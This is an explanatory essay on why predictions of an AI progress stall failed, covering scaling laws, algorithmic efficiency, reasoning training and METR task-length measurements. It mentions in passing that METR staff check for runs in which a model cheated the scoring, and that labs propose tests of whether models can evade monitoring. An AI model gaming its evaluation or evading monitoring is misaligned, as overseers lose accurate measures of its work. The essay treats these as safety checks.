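### One trick from 1986

The journalist James Somers made this argument in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), which also circulated as *Progress in AI seems like it's accelerating*. He wrote that AI had become deep learning, and that deep learning was backpropagation, the procedure that trains a neural network. It compares the network's output with the right answer, works back through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts the connections to reduce it. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published the key paper in 1986, but computers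 took another 26 years to become fast enough for the method to work well.

Somers suspected that the AI revolution might be ending. He thought progress might reach a plateau if researchers had already got nearly everything they could out of backpropagation. He looked for the next breakthrough among ideas that didn't work yet, such as Hinton's "capsules", an attempt to copy the columns of neurons in the brain.

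A few months later, the Google researcher François Chollet wrote that deep learning was yielding diminishing returns in vision and speech, where it had helped most. The psychologist Gary Marcus opened *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* with this remark and asked whether the method was approaching a wall.

Chollet may have been right about vision and speech, but fast progress continued in language. That progress relied on the transformer, which Google researchers had described in a paper posted in June 2017, three months before Somers's article. Developers still train transformers with backpropagation. Somers was right that backpropagation was old, but he couldn't predict from its age how much more progress it would produce.

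### Methods that had not improved

In May 2020, Matthew Hutson reported in *Science* that core progress had stalled in some fields of AI. JPT's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real* reprints the opening of his article, which covers four kinds of method.

Hutson's best-known example is pruning, which means removing connections from a neural network so that it takes less computation to run. He reported that a comparison of 81 pruning algorithms found no clear evidence of improvement over ten years. The underlying study, *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020), supports the weaker conclusion that the pruning papers it reviewed were too inconsistent to show how much progress there had been. A quarter of them compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with only one. They used 195 combinations of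 dataset and network, and the most common combination appeared in 22 papers.

Blalock and colleagues concluded that pruning works, since many methods shrink a network a lot with little or no loss of accuracy. But switching to a better network design generally helped more. Someone who followed only the pruning papers would have missed this larger source of improvement.

Hutson's example from image retrieval concerns loss functions, the formulas that define the error a network learns to reduce. Kevin Musgrave of Cornell compared about a dozen of them under the same conditions and found no gain in accuracy since 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) explains that many papers claimed to beat a classic method by more than 100% only because they reported extremely low accuracy for it.

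Recommendation systems, which suggest films or products, had the same problem. Hutson cited a test in which six of seven neural systems failed to beat much simpler, older methods. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and Cremonesi, 2019) reported a larger test, in which simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 neural systems from prestigious conferences. It described "a certain level of stagnation" in the field.

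In search, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, collected published results on a standard set of search problems from 2004. They found no upward trend, and the best scores were a decade old. However, when they added five neural models to a strong older system, one produced a real improvement.

In search, the stall ended before Hutson's article appeared. Jimmy Lin, a co-author of that study, had complained about "neural hype" in December 2018. He took it back a year later in *The neural hype, justified!*, which appeared online only in 2021. His main reason was the language model BERT. With BERT, "everything changed, nearly overnight", according to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020). Before BERT, most neural methods could not beat keyword search on the limited public data.

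Hutson's evidence about weak comparisons holds up well, but he wrote only about some fields. Others drew broader conclusions from it. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* cites his findings on search, recommendation and pruning among its reasons to doubt AI as a whole. That was a badly timed forecast for AI, because OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in the same week as Hutson's article.

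In *scaling hypothesis revisited*, the writer Gwern accepts much of the criticism. Many papers of that period reported small gains from elaborate systems that nobody heard of again, and some of the gains were not real. But Gwern also describes how large general models then made whole subfields obsolete, including text style transfer (rewriting a text in a different style). The literature of a subfield can therefore stagnate while the models that replace its methods improve elsewhere.

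### "Noob gains" and the cost of training

In 2022, phdead, an AI researcher on the forum LessWrong, made a more specific forecast in *We have achieved Noob Gains in AI*. The title refers to the quick progress beginners make in weightlifting. In phdead's view, impressive systems such as the image generator DALL-E 2 all scaled up the same approach, which was to train a giant transformer on a great deal of data.

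The post traced these systems to faster chips, better software and three research advances: the transformer, a better way of splitting a large model across many chips, and training on data without human labels. All three dated from 2018 or earlier, although training without labels only caught on in computer vision in 2020.

The largest training runs then cost around $10 million, and phdead wrote that nobody was willing to spend billions "yet". Chips were also improving more slowly. phdead therefore predicted that gains in performance would not accelerate over the next few years, and that the most studied areas would grow less.

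In a comment, Gwern restated the argument in a form that is easier to test:

- The recent gains came from using up a one-time surplus of cheap computing power, which a few small innovations had unlocked.
- PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, was about as large as models would get for the foreseeable future.
- Progress would again depend on new research ideas, which arrive unpredictably, so anyone extrapolating from the past few years would be very disappointed.

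Gwern was summarizing the view rather than endorsing it, and phdead called the summary "spot on".

The forecast failed within a year. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said training it cost more than $100 million. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion.

The forecast was wrong mainly about money. phdead thought companies were near the limit of what they would spend on services that didn't earn any. But by July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). One reader of the 2022 post had described how more useful models could bring in money to pay for larger ones, but thought this unlikely.

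Another reader objected that if the recent results had needed few fundamental advances, further results might need few as well, and a single new idea could support several more years of improvement. The same premise suggests both that new fundamental ideas are scarcer and that each one leads to more progress. We can't tell which effect is larger just from knowing that the ideas are old.

phdead later explained that "progress" in the post meant research innovations. Read that way, much of it is still defensible. But the post also made a prediction about performance, and that prediction was wrong.

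### The end of pretraining

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In December, he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as we know it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

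Sutskever was talking about one method, though many people took his remark as a sign that AI progress was ending. In the same talk, he discussed what might come next, including AI agents and letting models compute for longer before they answer.

A week after the talk, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that its benchmark results were much better than expected, although the version OpenAI eventually released was less impressive. The remarks about pretraining were reasonable given the evidence in 2024, but they looked premature by late 2026, when the figures cited by Cotra and Denain showed pretraining loss improving much faster than before.

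### GPT-5 and a measured update

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and many people were disappointed. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* offers one explanation. The original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, so the models that fixed this felt revolutionary. Later models had fewer such thresholds left to cross, so even a large improvement could feel small. Worry about a plateau persisted in September, when Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googler Who Sparked AI Boom Fears Progress Is Plateauing* (2025) reported on one of the researchers behind the transformer.

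Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a more careful assessment in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of the year, he had thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress in 2025. By August, he judged that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but without any very large jumps. He therefore lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research:

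| Full automation of AI research by | Estimate at the start of 2025 | Estimate in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| Start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

Greenblatt also thought that pretraining was giving weaker returns than before, and that GPT-5 probably did not rest on a much better pretrained model. But he did not conclude that AI was levelling off, and he took the year's results as evidence against the idea that progress had followed an S-curve that flattened soon after GPT-4. Redwood Research records that when a reader asked whether he was overreacting to one release, he answered that most of the change in his views did not come from GPT-5.

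He forecast that the length of task AI can finish would double about every 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, he expected models to need four more years to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. If a month is about 167 working hours, this implies that they could complete tasks of about 25 minutes in August 2025 and would reach a little over an hour by April 2026. According to Todd, they reached three hours that month, so even this moderate forecast has been too slow so far.

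### Jones on the transformer

In October 2025, Llion Jones, who helped invent the transformer, complained that AI research had narrowed around it. His complaint is only partly a forecast that old ideas would run out. He compared the situation with the years before 2017, when researchers kept adjusting recurrent neural networks, the earlier design for processing language. The transformer then made most of that work irrelevant. Jones feared that researchers were repeating the mistake by adjusting transformers when a breakthrough might be "just around the corner".

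He did not predict a stall. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that work on current technology would still bring a lot of value in the coming years. The suggestion that larger transformers might be approaching diminishing returns came from the surrounding article.

Jones's claim is about the variety of ideas, so the results of 2026 don't refute it. The growing similarity of AI papers on arXiv supports his claim. No one can check whether a better design would have turned up if more people had looked for one.

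### What happened in 2026

Chollet, who had seen diminishing returns in 2017, later devised ARC-AGI, a series of tests made up of puzzles that a system should not be able to solve from memory. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in small games without telling it the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, launched this version in March 2026. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1%.

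Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what information the model keeps between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's low score tripled when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. The table therefore lists scores under both setups for OpenAI's later models.

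| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The September score on the standard setup comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports both setups. The model scored 63 points without OpenAI's harness, so her title is fair only for the last 37. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) describes the first perfect score and users' complaints about the model's faults. The November scores on the standard setup appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is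 the New Bazooka*.

Small changes to the standard setup could explain part of the rise from under 1% to 79% in eight months, but hardly all of it.

Scores also improved outside large companies. The foundation also runs a contest on the previous version of the test, and all the winning programs are open source and run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

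Solutions to open problems in mathematics are harder to attribute to memorization, because those problems have no known answers. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Todd reports that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

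These results changed at least one sceptic's mind. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, partly because they seemed poor at producing insights near the limits of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew that reason because models were now solving important open problems. He also judged that they were close to human performance in forecasting.

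### Who predicted the pace best

In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared a range of forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The largest underestimates came from the general public and from superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. What they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

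| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI finishes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
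| AI solves a maths problem comparable to a Millennium problem | about 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Todd himself gave only a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected such progress in mathematics. Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

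Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When a low score doubles at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 2% to 4%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points each time will soon guess far too low.

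The scoring has weaknesses, since Todd graded his own forecasts and several of the largest surprises were in mathematics and programming, where AI improved unusually fast. He and most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment.

Other scorecards show more overly optimistic forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions and had settled five by August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

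In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of extremely fast progress. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised that estimate to about 75%. Todd's figure of 70% to 90% comes from another update on their project's blog, so it is not an independent check.

These results are compatible. Panels of forecasters underestimated progress, while some famous individuals and one deliberately aggressive scenario overestimated it. None of the scorecards supports the prediction of a stall.

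### Where the inference failed

The sceptics were right that the transformer and backpropagation are old, that many papers add little, and that researchers concentrate on few approaches. But they, or the people who cited them, were wrong to use these facts to predict what the best models could do.

One reason is that the typical paper is a poor guide to the best result. Even if 80 of 81 papers on a problem achieve nothing, the other one can move the field forward, and so can a model built for another purpose, as BERT was. Another reason is that phdead treated budgets as nearly fixed, but good results brought in more money.

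Some of the arguments also lack a date. Somers asked whether backpropagation was nearly exhausted but didn't say when anyone would know. A prediction that progress will slow eventually can't be proven wrong, and it is no guide to the next few years.

The next such forecast could still be right, even though the earlier ones failed. Each sceptic pointed to a different limit, and developers pushed some of those limits back but did not remove them. Training costs rose from about $10 million to about $1 billion between 2022 and 2024. Another hundredfold increase would bring a single training run to $100 billion, as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning per year in July 2026.

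## How scaling gets new abilities from old methods

Developers probably raised training budgets a hundredfold partly because they could predict some of what the money would buy. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's pretraining loss from its size, the amount of training data and the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). If the formula holds, a developer can keep the same method, use more chips and expect a lower loss.

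A model predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. At 40%, the loss would be 0.92.

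Predicting text well takes more than grammar. A model that can do arithmetic will predict the last line of a worked sum better than one that can't, so training on prediction pushes a model towards learning arithmetic. Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques mainly make use of the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

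The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind's 2022 paper on its model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- **L** is the pretraining loss.
- **N** is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- **D** is the number of tokens in the training data.
- **E** is the floor, the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
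- **A/N^α** is the extra loss due to the model's limited size. A sets how large it is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- **B/D^β** is the extra loss due to limited data, and B and β work the same way.

Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so the training compute C is about 6ND. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model larger has to train it on less text. If the developer always chooses the split that gives the lowest loss, the loss above the floor follows a simple power of compute:

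L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

DeepMind estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28, which makes the combined exponent 0.154. The value varies a lot between studies. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, got 0.093 with different data and a different way of dividing text into tokens. An earlier scaling law from OpenAI researchers (2020) had an exponent of about 0.05 and no floor.

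### Steady gains and diminishing returns

Suppose the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies it by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a drop of about 11%. Repeating the tenfold increase gives this:

| Training compute | Loss above the floor | Drop from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
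| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

If compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss above the floor falls by the same percentage every year. This is the steady progress that advocates of scaling describe. But the table also shows steeply diminishing returns. The first 9 units of extra compute lowered the loss by 0.11, and the last 9,000 lowered it by only 0.08. Both descriptions are correct, because exponential growth in compute makes up for the falling return on each unit.

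The law predicts loss, which is not the same as ability. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Few people would guess from those percentages that the last model could do original mathematics and the first could not. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer can therefore expect a larger model to be better without knowing what it will be able to do.

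### How fast compute grows, and what could stop it

Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the training compute of notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year. How much improvement that brings depends heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent | Drop in loss above the floor from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it | Time to halve it at 4.1-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000× | 9.8 years |
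| 0.093 | 19% | 1,700× | 5.3 years |
| 0.154 | 30% | 90× | 3.2 years |

Better chips can supply only part of that growth. If they improve at the pace of Moore's law, about 32-fold per decade, they contribute a factor of 1.4 a year. The remaining factor of 2.9 has to come mostly from higher spending. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise another hundredfold, to $100 billion, by 2028 or 2029.

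The leading companies keep their training compute secret, but Anthropic disclosed some figures in December 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Outside estimates put GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year from there, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026, at least twenty times what most of these Claude models used.

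So leading models kept improving without following the old trend in compute. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent improvement. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not simply move the compute to a later stage of training. But "most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more compute. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies' figures could be higher.

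A lack of money could end the growth in compute, and Gundlach and colleagues add energy, chip supply and regulation as possible limits. Training text could also run out, as Sutskever warned in 2024. If the supply of data is fixed, the term B/D^β in the Chinchilla formula stays the same however large the model becomes.

Developers could also slow down on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) because he thought work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. If capabilities levelled off after such a decision, that would not mean the methods had stopped working.

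### Reaching the same loss with less compute

Algorithmic progress in pretraining means reaching the same loss with less compute. If an old method needs 100 units of compute and a new one needs 10, the new method is ten times as efficient, and switching to it lowers the loss as much as using ten times the compute with the old one.

A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out where that gain came from. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a given loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions gave 21.7, but all the changes together, including the switch to the transformer, gave only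 a factor of 7.9, because some overlapped. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, the total stayed below 100.

They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. For comparison with the transformer, they used the LSTM, a recurrent network that was a standard design for language before 2017. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage widened. Extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, the results look like this:

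| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes combined | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because efficiency gains multiply. The second row covers the switch from the 2020 scaling law to the Chinchilla law. The 2020 law allocated too much of any extra compute to larger models and too little to more data, and the resulting inefficiency grew with the compute budget.

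The transformer's gain over the older design depends on scale because the two designs' losses fall with compute at different exponents. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.08) for an old design and as C^(−0.10) for a new one, where C is compute. To match the old design at compute C, the new design needs compute proportional to C^0.8, so its efficiency advantage grows as C^0.2. If it is 10 times as efficient in a small experiment, it will be about 160 times as efficient with a million times the compute.

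The exact multipliers are uncertain because they depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the figure of 352 considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also don't know which developers followed which scaling law, and their total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Better data and many small inventions could account for the difference. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported, since its lead widened within the tested range, from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

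Scale dependence also makes the rate of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers, where the advantage stays at a constant factor of two. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks the problem is small in practice, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months rather than against a design from decades ago.

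*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no improvement until there is enough training compute to exploit them. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas for new algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, ten times the research compute with the same staff would make progress 2.8 times as fast.

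### What this means for a field with old key references

In this reconstruction, two changes, described in papers from 2017 and 2022, account for 88% of the efficiency gain. Many smaller inventions, which presumably fill most of the literature, account for the rest. So a field's models can improve quickly even when its key references are few and old and many of its recent papers add little.

Methods from older papers became more useful as developers used them at a larger scale, even when the ideas hadn't changed. At 2017 levels of compute, the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM. At 2023 levels, even an early version of the transformer was about 352 times as efficient.

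But the same result gives sceptics a better argument than the age of references does. If most algorithmic gains depend on growing compute, they would slow when compute growth slows. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture, and suggest that future progress may depend on finding another such change, which makes Jones's complaint that research is too narrow more serious.

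It also means small experiments can miss a good idea. A design that looks slightly worse on a university's budget could be much better on a large company's, and nobody would find out without paying for a large training run.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Pretraining loss changed little between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models.

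Reinforcement learning for reasoning uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths exercises with known results or code that has to pass tests. Training makes the model more likely to use the kind of reasoning that led to its successful attempts. Over time, the model learns to reason at greater length before it answers, which uses more compute per answer. Users can often get better results by letting it reason longer.

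Raschka describes the division of labour this way: pretraining gives the model knowledge, and later training lets it access that knowledge. Pretraining loss measures only the first part. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Faisal reports them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
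| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a rough lower limit on a model's capability but no upper limit.

In the dispute between the two companies, Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. It would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Lorica notes has its own alignment problems. Kaplan would rather combine a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

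Estimates of how much reinforcement learning contributes vary with the period studied. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth about ten times the pretraining compute, though the models cost more to run. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, covers 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So roughly half of the improvement (with an error range of 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss. All 19 were reasoning models, so this doesn't include the initial jump from the switch to reasoning. The leading closed models may differ.

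The benefits of reinforcement learning may be narrower than those of pretraining. Epoch AI found no acceleration in progress on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. One explanation it offers is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like these.

### Scaling, a new idea, or both?

Moving from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points, mainly through a change of method, and moving from o1 to o3 added another 6.5, mainly through scaling. *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* says that OpenAI increased both training compute and reasoning at answer time by another factor of ten, and that more compute improved reinforcement learning just as it had improved pretraining. The split between method and scaling is approximate, because o1 also needed extra compute and o3 probably included other improvements.

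Reinforcement learning is decades older than the transformer, but OpenAI's o1 introduced a recipe that made it work for reasoning in large language models. That recipe depended on earlier scaling, because a model that never solves a problem produces no successful attempts to reinforce. OpenAI needed a new idea to start this second way of improving models, which it could then scale too.

Some of the gain could be a one-time boost. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a discussion from 2025, suggests that progress sped up while reinforcement learning was catching up with the scale of pretraining. A developer that starts out using 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining can increase its reinforcement learning a hundredfold while only doubling its total compute. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute, unless the developer takes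 compute away from pretraining. The discussion estimates that if the boost ended soon, it would have brought the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

### Pretraining speeds up again

Pretraining began to contribute more in 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own unpublished code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then.

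Part of that jump could be delayed progress. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research and unused computing capacity all at once. This is plausible, and if true, the rate since February is a poor guide to the future. The average fall from GPT-4 at 0.91 to the model at 0.76 was between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times.

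The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurements, partly because newer models train on more code and OpenAI tested them on code. Ivanov checked this for open models and found that losses on code, web text and other material gave much the same result. A change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens could have distorted the comparison with the oldest models, but that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026.

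Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate since February 2026, the loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69, but at the earlier rate it would take more than three years. Knowing how much of the recent fall came from compute and how much from better algorithms would help in judging which rate is more likely to last. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates, which OpenAI has not published.

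## The length of task an AI model can finish

A falling loss shows that a model predicts text better, but it doesn't measure how much work the model can do. METR's time horizon measures this more directly, by comparing AI models with people on the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the graph of time horizons since 2019 has convinced many people that AI is advancing exponentially. The horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months recently. These doubling times are much better established than the horizon of any single recent model.

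### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. The tasks mainly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the time they take a person ranges from seconds to about 30 hours. The measurement has five steps:

1. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours.
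2. The AI model attempts each task about six times, using software tools, and a program scores the results. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that gives the model's chance of success for each task length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.
5. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

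The curve in step 3 has this formula, where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve:

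| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 91% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

METR times people who have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

### How fast the horizon has doubled

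Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, per year.

In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and re-estimated the length of task that 14 models can finish (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR did not retest any models from before 2023, so its new long-run trend uses their old estimates.

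| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2019 | Revised, with old estimates before 2023 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10× |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17× |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. The table uses the unrounded figure, so it gives 3.6 instead of 3.3.

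The doubling time is shorter for later starting dates with both sets of tasks. Growth has been speeding up, so a single exponential does not strictly describe the whole period. However, the estimates since 2024 rest on only a few models and cover a period when developers were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which may have given a one-time boost.

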